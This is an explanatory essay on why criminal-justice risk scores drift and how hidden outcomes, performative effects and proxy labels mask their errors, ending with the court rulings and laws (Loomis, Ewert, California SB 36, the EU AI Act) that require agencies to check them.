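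Staff can learn which answers produce which scores. A probation officer who wants to get someone into a programme that takes only high-risk people may then choose the more serious answer to a question about attitudes. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same incentive for hospital patients, who might exaggerate their symptoms if they know that a high-risk label brings extra care. In both cases the recorded inputs change but the person's risk doesn't, so the high-scoring group includes more people whose risk is lower than their score implies. Tools that depend on staff judgement are more exposed to this than the PSA.

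Judges' use of the scores can change too. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). A 2011 state law had made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Even these changes faded over time as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

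The economist Albright used the same state's records from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effects of predicted risks and recommendations, which judges usually receive together. The recommendations changed while the predicted risks stayed the same, and the recommendations independently affected judges' decisions. An institution can therefore alter who goes free, and hence whose outcomes it later observes, by changing the recommendation attached to a score.

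New York may have gone through something similar. In its report on the first year of bail reform, the Center for Court Innovation (2021) found that the reform had large effects in early 2020, but that judges went back to setting bail later that year. This was partly because legislators had amended the law, but city data suggest that judges were also setting bail more often for other reasons.

Neither reversal directly makes a tool's weights wrong. But if judges gradually stop releasing higher-risk defendants, or release them under stricter conditions, the outcomes that can be observed come from a different group or from people under different conditions. An analyst who saw missed court dates fall in those years could easily mistake a change in judges' decisions for a change in defendants' behaviour.

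### Predictions that change the outcome

The tool itself can also cause drift, because officials act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provided a mathematical framework for this. They write θ for a model's settings, which for a points table are the points. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution makes its decisions with that model. Standard methods assume a fixed distribution D. With D(θ), whoever chooses the model also chooses, in part, the data that will later serve to judge it. A model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

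PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Here z is one person's characteristics and outcome, and the loss measures how far the prediction was from the outcome.

A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome more likely. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a self-defeating traffic forecast, where an app predicts a quiet road and drivers switch to it and fill it up. Perdomo and colleagues give a self-fulfilling example, in which a bank charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. In a court, a high risk score tends to be self-defeating if it leads to a reminder or a lift to the hearing, but may be self-fulfilling if it leads to conditions so strict that the defendant loses a job.

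Perdomo and colleagues use a simple model of a biased coin that can easily be adapted to a court. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and that without any tool, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would be arrested again. Officials treat people with higher scores more harshly, so each percentage point a prediction is above 50% raises the group's actual rate by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

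The tool initially predicts that 70% of the first group will be arrested again, but 75% are. An analyst notices the gap and refits the tool to predict 75%, and the rate then rises to 76.25%. After further rounds, the prediction and the actual rate are both 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that refitting it to its own data returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. The tool is now perfectly calibrated, but the current records don't reveal that the rate would be 70% without it.

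The model with the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest average error once its predictions have influenced outcomes, is worse still. In the same example, the average squared error is smallest if the tool predicts 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, although the actual rates are then 80% and 20%. The predictions are exaggerated, but they push the groups' actual rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict and reduces the error from 0.179 to 0.170. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An agency that selected tools purely by their accuracy in use could end up rewarding steering.

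When an institution uses a cut-off, refitting a tool may never correct a self-defeating prediction. Suppose 40% of a group would miss court without help and 20% with it, and the court helps everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%. The tool predicts 40%, the court helps, and 20% miss their hearings. An analyst then refits the tool so that it predicts 20%, which leads the court to withdraw its help, and 40% miss their hearings. Refitting on each new year's data would make the prediction alternate between 40% and 20% indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of this cycle. They also prove that repeated refitting settles if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the loss function meets certain conditions. A cut-off breaks the first requirement because raising a prediction from 24% to 25% makes the court help everyone in the group.

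Economists have disputed whether a prediction that influences its own outcome can ever be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps, at least one prediction will still come true after it is published. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

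The example of the court with the cut-off shows that an accurate prediction can still be undesirable. If the tool's predictions fall at random just above or just below 25%, so that three in four people get help, then 25% of people miss court and the predictions are right on average. But the court could have reduced the rate to 20% by helping everyone.

In the framework's basic form, the same model always produces the same data. This did not hold in Kentucky, where judges responded to risk assessment one way just after the law changed and another way later. A stable model can therefore become unstable when officials' habits change.

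### Accurate, and harmful

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful tool can still predict well. In its example, a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit from it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays high or even rises.

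The same thing can happen with lifts to court. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. Group A attends 90% of the time with or without a lift, while group B attends 70% of the time with a lift and 50% without.

| Who gets a lift | Group A attends | Group B attends | Missed hearings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, or only B | 90% | 70% | 40 | 0.66 |
| Only A, or nobody | 90% | 50% | 60 | 0.74 |

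If a court used to drive every defendant and now gives lifts only to those most likely to attend, it moves from the first row to the second. Twenty more people miss their hearings, yet the AUC improves. The reverse happens at a court that used to drive nobody and now uses the tool to find the people who need a lift. It moves from the second row to the first and prevents 20 missed hearings, but its AUC gets worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that an institution like this second court might withdraw a beneficial policy because its model seemed to be failing.

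To interpret a change in AUC, an agency therefore needs to know what it did before it had the tool, who gets the intervention now, and whether the outcome is desirable. Even then, the inference holds only under restrictive assumptions. The proof covers a single yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. The researchers tested it with simulations, but not with records of real patients. In some simulations, a harmful policy raised the AUC by more than 0.1, but the results don't establish how often this happens in practice.

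Calibration is more informative than the AUC here. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after an institution starts using it, either the treatment didn't change or it changed only for people on whom it has no effect. So if a court buys a tool to reduce missed hearings and the tool's original percentages are still exactly right a year later, either the tool has had no effect or some other change has cancelled its effect.

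In the lifts example, a calibration check would catch the harm at first, because the tool predicts that 70% of group B will attend and only 50% do. If an analyst treats the gap as ordinary drift and refits the tool to 50%, the next check will find nothing wrong. The agency will still have evidence of the harm only if it keeps the original predictions and the attendance figures from before it introduced the tool. To separate the tool's effect from that of a simultaneous change in the law, the agency would also need an experiment that gives only some officials the tool.

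### Which changes could have been foreseen?

New York's legislators set the date of their bail reform months ahead, and the New York City Criminal Justice Agency planned for it. Its validation plan includes monitoring whether the tool still predicts missed court dates and how judges use it. The agency planned to track how many people it scored, the distribution of their scores and recommendations, the judges' decisions, and attendance from the first hearing to the end of the case. It also planned to separate cases by whether the new law still allowed bail. With these figures, the agency can detect a change in P(x), the mix of people being scored, within weeks. Once enough cases have closed, it can also detect a change in P(y given x), the likelihood that people with given characteristics miss court.

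People could also have foreseen that the reminders would reduce missed court dates, but nobody could have predicted from the text of the law that missed dates would fall by two-fifths in the city and hardly change elsewhere. Judges' return to old habits was a surprise in Kentucky, but by 2020 Stevenson's study was in print, and any court introducing a tool could have expected its judges to do the same.

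By April 2020, any court administrator could see that the year's cases would be a poor guide to later ones, even though nobody could have predicted the date of the pandemic. New offences and police campaigns are usually announced, but the people who maintain a risk tool may not hear about them. That problem is even less excusable when the court itself makes the change, for example by issuing fewer warrants or rewording a recommendation.

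When a score triggers an action meant to change behaviour, an agency can foresee what kind of performative effect the tool will have. Before the tool goes live, the agency can record what a high score will lead to, whether that should raise or lower the outcome, and what the outcome rates were without the tool. Once the tool is in use, the agency can no longer observe those rates for the people it affects.

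## Why do recorded outcomes hide some mistakes?

Counting outcomes is the basic way to test a risk tool, but the decision that follows a score often determines whether there is any outcome to count. A court can see whether a released defendant comes back, but a detained defendant can't miss court, because jail staff bring him there. If the tool wrongly labelled him high risk, nothing that happens afterwards will show it. The opposite mistake does leave a record, and if a defendant with a low score is released and commits a serious crime, the case can be in the newspapers within days.

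Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a recorded outcome is called a "label" in machine learning. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the data, which come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that the problem also affects child protection and tax audits. A tax office misses the opposite kind of error from a court. Its auditors open the returns with high scores, so they discover the false alarms but never learn about fraud in the low-scoring returns that nobody opens.

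Analysts can make the problem worse by misreading the records of people who were detained. A court database may show "no missed hearing" for someone who spent the whole period in jail. If an analyst counts that as good attendance, every high-risk label that led to detention looks like a mistake. Leaving detained people out avoids this error, but the result then describes only the people whom judges released.

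### From 12% to 52%

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court. Judges release 600 of them, and 120 of those fail to appear, which is 20%. Nobody knows what the other 400 would have done. If all of them would have attended, the failure rate with everyone released would have been 120 in 1,000, or 12%. If all of them would have stayed away, it would have been 520 in 1,000, or 52%. In general:

lowest possible rate = share released × failure rate among the released = 0.6 × 20% = 12%

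highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share detained = 12% + 40% = 52%

The width of the range equals the share of people detained. A court with perfect records of a million such cases would still have a 40-point range, because more cases reduce chance error but don't supply the missing outcomes.

The consequences for the tool are worse than the range suggests. Suppose the judges followed the tool exactly, detaining the 400 people it labelled high risk and releasing the 600 it labelled low risk. The same records then fit both of these extremes:

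| | None of the 400 would have missed court | All of the 400 would have missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "low risk" labels | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong "high risk" labels | 400 | 0 |
| Share of all labels that were right | 48% | 88% |
| Share of people prone to miss court whom the tool labelled high risk | 0% | 77% |

Defendants who look the same in the database may have quite different risks, because a judge may know things that the data omit. For this reason, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) warns against using the outcomes of released defendants to estimate the risk of similar defendants in jail. Suppose judges released 50 other defendants with high scores and 20 of them missed court. An analyst who assumed a 40% risk for the 400 in jail could be wrong if, for example, the 50 had relatives in the courtroom who promised to bring them back.

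Rambachan and colleagues replace the guess with an explicit limit on how much the two groups could differ. If the detained people in the example were at least as risky as the released, but no more than twice as risky, between 80 and 160 of the 400 would have missed court. The overall rate would then lie between 20% and 28%. This range is much more useful, but it could be wrong if the limit is wrong.

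An agency can also work backwards from the tool's predictions. If they average 30% across all 1,000 people, they imply 300 missed court dates, and 180 of the detained people would have to have missed court had they been released. That is a rate of 45%, more than twice the rate among the released, and people who know the court can discuss whether it is believable. Rambachan and colleagues did something similar with personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unseen differences suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the unseen differences would have to be for that gap to disappear.

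### Strict and lenient judges

Disagreement between judges gives courts evidence about detained people without requiring new data. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan. If a rota assigns cases to judges, the judges receive similar defendants, and some of the people a strict judge detains will resemble people a lenient judge releases.

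Suppose the judge in the example is strict, releasing 600 of 1,000 people and seeing 120 missed court dates. A lenient colleague with 1,000 similar defendants releases 800 and sees 180. The lenient judge's range is 18% to 38%. Apart from chance, the true rate should be the same for both groups, so it has to lie in both ranges. This reduces the uncertainty from 40 percentage points to 20.

This requires only that the cases are similar and that the judges affect attendance solely through their release decisions. The second condition is easy to break. If the lenient judge also orders more supervision or explains the next hearing more clearly, the two courts' outcomes are no longer comparable.

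Narrowing the range to a single figure requires stronger assumptions. The lenient judge released 200 more people, and 60 more court dates were missed, a rate of 30%. One approach is to imagine a third judge who releases everybody. If the last 200 people also missed court 30% of the time, there would be 240 missed dates in 1,000, or 24%. Arnold and colleagues have used more elaborate versions of this extrapolation.

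A different formula appears in Chen, Li and Mao (2023), *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. For two judges with equal caseloads it reduces to:

overall risk = difference in missed dates ÷ difference in releases = (180 − 120) ÷ (800 − 600) = 30%

Here 30% is the estimate for all 1,000 defendants, not just the additional 200. It is correct if the defendants whose release depends on which judge they get are, on average, exactly as risky as all defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula needs a condition of this sort and call the condition overly strong. The same four numbers therefore give 24% or 30%, depending on the calculation. A tool that predicted an average of 30% would be right if the 30% estimate is correct, but would overstate the risk by a quarter if the 24% estimate is correct.

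The extrapolation also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus others. But judges may be lenient about different things. Suppose the lenient judge releases 300 people whom the strict one would hold, but holds 100 whom the strict one would release. If 75 of the 300 miss court and 15 of the 100 would have missed it if released, the totals are again 200 more releases and 60 more missed dates. The calculation still gives 30%, although the actual rates are 25% in the first group and 15% in the second. Rambachan and colleagues consider the assumption particularly unlikely to hold when the comparison relies on randomly assigned decision-makers.

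### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method that uses judges' disagreement without guessing anyone's missing outcome. It is called contraction because it only shrinks the group of released people.

An analyst takes the lenient judge's 800 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and ranks them by the tool's score. On paper, she detains the 200 with the highest scores. That leaves 600 people, the same number that the strict judge released, and she counts their missed court dates. If 80 of the 180 missed dates belong to the 200 people she removed, the remaining 600 have 100, compared with the strict judge's 120, so the tool's selection was better than the strict judge's. Removing 200 people at random would have left about 135 missed dates, so a tool that left that many would have a serious fault in its ranking, at least among the people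 the lenient judge released.

Judges' private information doesn't distort this count, because the analyst uses what people actually did. But the 100 missed dates reflect the decisions of both the tool and the lenient judge, who had already detained 200 people. On its own, the tool might have released 50 of those 200 in place of 50 others. If the remaining 550 people had 90 missed dates, the tool's total would be between 90 and 140, depending on how many of those 50 missed theirs. The strict judge's 120 falls within that range. Rambachan and colleagues note more generally that contraction gives a single value from a range of possible ones.

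Contraction also can't assess a policy that would release a larger share of defendants than the most lenient judge does. If that judge releases 80% of defendants, researchers can use the records to test the effect of releasing 70%, but not 90%.

### The New York bail study

The best-known application is a study by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018), which produced the simulated 24.7% cut in pretrial crime and 41.9% cut in jailing mentioned earlier. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail records to predict missed court dates, the risk judges had to focus on under state law. They then used the differences between judges to compare the model's choices with those of stricter judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the comparison confirmed that the model predicted risk much more accurately than judges, who released many high-risk people while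 jailing low-risk ones.

Contraction cannot establish either of the two headline figures. Using the model to reduce jailing means releasing people whom judges jailed, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released. Cutting crime without jailing more people also requires releasing some of them, while detaining others whom judges released. The evidence is strongest for making a lenient judge's court stricter by using the model to choose additional people to detain.

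Judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violence, and a model that predicts attendance would then beat them at a task they weren't attempting. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also checked rearrest, violence and racial disparities, and the model did better on those too. Rambachan later examined 758,027 decisions from the same city, using a method that allows for judges' own preferences and for information only they had. He concluded that at least 32% of the judges made decisions that accurate predictions could not explain, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

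### When every judge follows the same score

All these methods depend on disagreement between judges, which a successful risk tool removes. If both judges in the example detain everyone above the same cut-off, each releases 600 people, about 120 of whom miss a court date. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, there is nobody for contraction to remove, and the range returns to 12% to 52%.

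The evidence weakens well before judges agree completely. If two judges each hear 1,000 cases and release 600 and 800 defendants, the 30% estimate has a standard error, a measure of typical chance variation, of about 8 percentage points. If the more lenient judge releases only 620, the standard error is about 70 points and the estimate is useless. Ludwig and Mullainathan count consistency among the potential benefits of algorithms in court, and defendants may well prefer it to having their release depend on which judge they get. But an agency that achieves consistency can no longer use differences between judges as a natural experiment, so it has to find other evidence, for example by deciding some cases at random.

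One proposed method for filling in missing outcomes is especially dangerous here. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by De-Arteaga and colleagues that assumes cases would have turned out badly if decision-makers consistently reject cases of that kind. Independent judges who all refuse to release someone may well have good reasons. But if they are all following one tool, the analyst would be checking the tool's predictions against decisions the tool itself had produced, and its high-risk labels would always appear correct.

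### Refitting on the people who went free

Missing outcomes also affect the next version of the tool, because refitting tends to correct underestimates of risk and preserve overestimates. Suppose a court detains everyone whose predicted risk of missing a hearing is above 30%. If the tool predicts 20% for a group whose true risk is 50%, the court releases them, about half miss their hearings, and the next refit corrects the estimate. If the tool instead predicts 50% for a group whose true risk is 20%, the court detains them all, and the analyst who refits the tool has no outcomes with which to correct the error.

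Chance alone can start this. Suppose a group's true risk of missing court is 25%, a court releases 100 of its members each year, and an analyst refits the tool each year to the latest year's results. In about one year in ten, more than 30 of the 100 will miss court. The refitted tool then places the group above the cut-off, and the court stops releasing its members. Over ten years this would happen to about two-thirds of such groups, and none of them would fall back below the cut-off.

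*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines performative prediction, in which a tool changes the outcomes it predicts, when the institution learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts. Earlier proofs that repeated refitting settles on a stable model assumed that the institution learns everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that refitting only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the correct one as the set of permitted models allows, even when nobody's behaviour responds to the predictions.

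Their remedy is to give each rejected person a range of possible risks and refit against the worst case in it. The range comes from similar people whom the institution accepted. If people with a score of 5 miss court half the time, and one more point can't change the risk by more than 15 percentage points, then people with a score of 6 have a risk between 35% and 65%. With this method, the model eventually stays within a known distance of the stable model that full information would give:

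distance ≤ κ ÷ (1 − η)

Here κ is the largest error that missing outcomes can introduce in one refit, and η is the largest share of an existing error that can carry over into the next. Over repeated refits, errors can build up to twice κ if η is 0.5, and to ten times κ if η is 0.9. η increases as people's behaviour responds more strongly to the tool, so a gap in the records that would do little harm in a stable population can do a lot of harm where the tool changes behaviour.

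In a simulated lending market, the average range of possible risk for rejected applicants narrowed from 100 percentage points to about 8. Old records helped because earlier models had accepted different people. This gives courts another reason to keep outcomes from before they adopted a tool. But the method needs a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar people, and that limit can't be estimated from accepted cases alone when the cut-off is fixed. Valdrighi and colleagues treated the limit as known in their main experiments, but in another they estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random.

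### When the outcome is a substitute

Even for people who go free, the recorded outcome may not be the event that matters. An arrest is a proxy for a crime, and it depends on the police as well as the person. Suppose 30 of every 100 people released in each of two districts commit an offence, and police arrest 18 of the 30 in the first district and 9 in the second. A tool that predicts 18% and 9% is perfectly calibrated against arrests, but it wrongly makes people in the first district look twice as likely to offend. A tool that correctly predicted a 30% risk of offending in both districts would fail the same calibration test.

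An agency can even score better on this test by making its tool worse. In the two districts, a tool that ignores where people live has an AUC of 0.50 for arrests. Adding the district raises the AUC to 0.60 but doesn't help identify who commits offences, since the offending rates are equal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that extra data can't harm a prediction, because the algorithm will discard whatever is uninformative. Here the algorithm would keep the district, because it helps predict arrests.

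Proxy outcomes also make differences between groups hard to interpret. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that among Kentucky defendants with the same PSA prediction, recorded crime rates differed by race, and were sometimes higher for white defendants and sometimes higher for Black defendants. Differences in conduct, in policing or in whom judges released could all produce such gaps.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls biases in recorded medical outcomes "fundamentally unobservable" from ordinary records alone. It suggests comparing several proxies or examining a subset of records more closely. A probation service could compare arrests with crimes that victims report, which depend less on where officers patrol. If a tool predicts higher risk in one district than in another, and the same gap appears in arrests but not in victims' reports, a difference in policing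 becomes a more likely explanation. The comparison is weaker if victims in one district are more reluctant to call the police.

### When the outcome arrives late

Between 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded their predictions of whether 960 defendants would reoffend. Twenty years later, Gottfredson compared these predictions with what had happened and found a correlation of only about 0.2, as Ludwig and Mullainathan recount. The long follow-up allowed a thorough assessment of the judges' predictions from the 1970s, but by then it was of little use for correcting them.

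Risk tools have the same problem over a shorter period. If a tool predicts reoffending within three years, then at the end of 2026 complete outcomes exist only for people released by the end of 2023. Suppose a change in charging policy made the tool inaccurate at the start of 2025. Outcomes for everyone released that year won't be complete until the end of 2028, when a service that scores 10,000 people a year will have scored 40,000 since the change. If the developers revise the tool in the meantime, those outcomes will be for a version no longer in use. An analyst can run the new version on the old cases if the service kept every answer that version needs, but this doesn't show how it performs on the people being scored now.

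A shorter follow-up can reveal a change sooner, but it measures the change less precisely. Suppose 30% of a group normally reoffend within three years of release, and 12% do so within the first six months. If the three-year rate rises by a third, to 40%, the change is fairly easy to detect. The equivalent rise at six months is from 12% to 16%, and detecting it equally reliably takes about three times as many people. A six-month check also misses people who begin to reoffend later, for instance when their supervision ends.

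## What must courts and agencies check by law?

An agency that never checks its risk tool for errors can go years without learning of any, especially if it has no other predictor to compare the tool with. Some courts and legislatures have therefore ordered agencies to check. A few of these orders require a test that could show the tool is wrong, but agencies can comply with others by producing a document.

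### Loomis: a warning on the file

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Officials included COMPAS scores in the report they prepared for his sentencing. He argued that he couldn't check the scores because the company that developed COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he had seen the scores and could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as the entry giving him 12 earlier arrests. That check would let a defendant find a wrong answer, but not an error in how the software weighs the answers, such as adding points where it should subtract them.

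The court did require that judges not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison, and that any presentence report with COMPAS scores include four written cautions. The first three are that the weights are secret, that nobody has finished validating the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The fourth is that tools need constant monitoring and "re-norming", which means recalculating what the scores imply for the current population.

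Most of the evidence the court discussed came from other states, and it conflicted. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by prisoners there. A 2010 study for the same department found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. A Wisconsin judge could not learn from either one how often people with a given score reoffended in that state.

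Officials who write presentence reports must include the cautions, and judges are expected to bear them in mind. The court also wrote that places using such tools must have the capacity to monitor them, but it didn't specify who should do this, how or by when. An official can comply by pasting the same four paragraphs into every report, including the one about the need for monitoring, even if nobody monitors the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required sentencing judges to put the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

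### Ewert: a duty to find out

Two years after Loomis, the Supreme Court of Canada (2018) went further in Ewert v. Canada. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had complained since 2000 about psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used on Indigenous prisoners. The case concerned five of these tools, which their developers had tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert's results influenced his security level, his requests for escorted absences and the service's parole recommendations.

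Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The court held that a statistical score is information about a prisoner, so the service must take steps to rely on scores that predict well. It rejected the government's arguments that the law covered only the gathering and recording of information, and that a score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only more or less predictive.

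The lower courts had disagreed about what Ewert needed to prove. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against him because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. He could hardly have shown this, because his own expert expected some cultural bias but couldn't say whether it was tolerable or profound, and nobody had completed the analyses that might have settled the question. The Supreme Court held that Ewert didn't have to prove the tools wrong, and that the service had breached its duty by doing nothing to resolve credible doubts it had known about since 2000.

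This matters a great deal for statistical errors because the agency, not the prisoner, usually has the data needed to prove them. Under the Court of Appeal's rule, an agency could have protected itself by not doing the research.

The Supreme Court required the service, at a minimum, to research whether and how far the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them. The service might then have to modify the tools or stop using them. But the court set no deadline and granted only a declaration that the service had breached its duty. Every decision based on the tools stood unless a prisoner challenged it separately. Two of the nine judges dissented on this part.

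Six years later, the service had still not responded publicly to the judgment, according to the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24*. But the Investigator, who handles complaints from federal prisoners, credited the service with commissioning a review by outside academics, who examined 91 studies of 22 tools. Most of the tools met a minimum standard of validity, but most also predicted less well for Indigenous people, and two of the service's own tools were among the weakest.

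The Correctional Service of Canada had also tested a tool itself. Its *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) concluded that the scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level, still had predictive validity for Indigenous men. The scale was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case, and the academics' review did not cover it. After the Investigator recommended better communication about such work, the service published the *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025).

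The court's main concern was that the tools might overestimate Indigenous prisoners' risk, and findings about predictive validity may not settle it. A study that measured only how well a tool ranked these prisoners by risk would not reveal that it overstated all their risks by a third.

British Columbia evaluated its own tool for people under supervision and found that it predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous clients, according to RREV, a newsletter on the province's website that also discusses Ewert. The evaluation also found that some probation officers recorded a need only if they thought it had contributed to the person's offending, while others recorded it whenever it was present. Two people with the same problems could therefore get different answers on the form.

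### Laws with a timetable

California's Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least once every three years, whereas neither court set a date for another check. Agencies must measure how accurately and reliably a tool assesses the risk of a missed court date and a new offence, and look for disparate effects by gender, race or ethnicity. They must also publish the validation studies and the tool's weights, so Californian defendants don't face the secrecy that Loomis did.

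Validating a tool every three years can uncover an error, but the law sets no minimum result, so an agency can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. An agency that reports only the AUC can also miss predicted percentages that are badly wrong. If a fault appeared the day after a validation, a county that scores 5,000 people a year could score almost 15,000 before the next validation was due.

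The interval is shorter in federal prisons, where the First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review and validate PATTERN every year. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued more general rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring.

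The monitoring is supposed to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting in which an agency uses it, which covers most causes of drift. But the memorandum doesn't specify how often to monitor or which measure of accuracy to use. One agency might follow thousands of people and count outcomes, while another might only confirm that the software is running and that few people have complained. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, and an agency that regards a score as one consideration among many may decide that the rules don't apply. The rules don't bind state courts or state probation services.

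### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement bodies use them to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. It bans such predictions if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. For permitted systems, it divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

A provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. A deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions and give the provider relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

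Of these duties, the provider's comes closest to requiring a test, because nobody can analyse a risk tool's performance properly without data on outcomes. But courts, police and probation services usually hold that data, and law enforcement deployers don't have to hand over sensitive operational data. The deployer's duty depends heavily on the instructions. If they require a probation service to count reoffences for each score, the service has to run a calibration check. If they only require it to report malfunctions, it can comply without learning whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk reoffend.

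Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A service that kept them for only six months would delete them long before it could know who had reoffended within two years.

The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies an incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must normally report it to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. These reports can alert authorities to errors that somebody has noticed, but a wrong high-risk label that keeps a man in prison may produce no noticeable incident and so may never be reported.

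Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties will apply to risk tools in criminal justice from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Authorities that already use a tool have longer to comply. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the date by which the probation organisations must meet most of the requirements for OxRec, which they have used since 2018. The report predates the amendment, but the European Commission's proposal for the amendment kept the 2030 date for public authorities, so this is probably still the deadline. The duties start earlier for an existing system if its design changes significantly after the general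 start date. This gives agencies a reason to put off updating outdated tools, because an agency that significantly redesigns one in 2028 might have to comply at once instead of waiting until 2030.

### Is a formula an AI system?

The Act's duties apply only if the tool is an "AI system", and many risk tools are formulas that a person could work out with a calculator. The Dutch probation organisations argued that OxRec isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree with the Inspectorate on this point, noting that most machine-learning systems also stop learning before anyone uses them.

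The harder question is whether the tool "infers" how to produce its output. The Inspectorate argued that OxRec does. Its developers applied a statistical method called Cox regression to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, including whether and when each one reoffended, to calculate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk. The Inspectorate regards this as supervised machine learning because the weights came from cases with known outcomes. It concluded that STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, three points tables for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, do not infer, because people devised their scoring rules.

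Bijlsma and colleagues think that both conclusions are open to challenge. In Cox regression, a researcher decides which characteristics count and how they combine, and the calculation supplies only the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, for example, young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. If a court counted only this kind of learning as inference, it would exclude OxRec, but it would also exclude naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters that computer scientists routinely call machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that simple machine learning and classical statistics do not differ in principle. Which name people use depends partly on their discipline and on whether they want to explain something or predict it, and OxRec's purpose is prediction.

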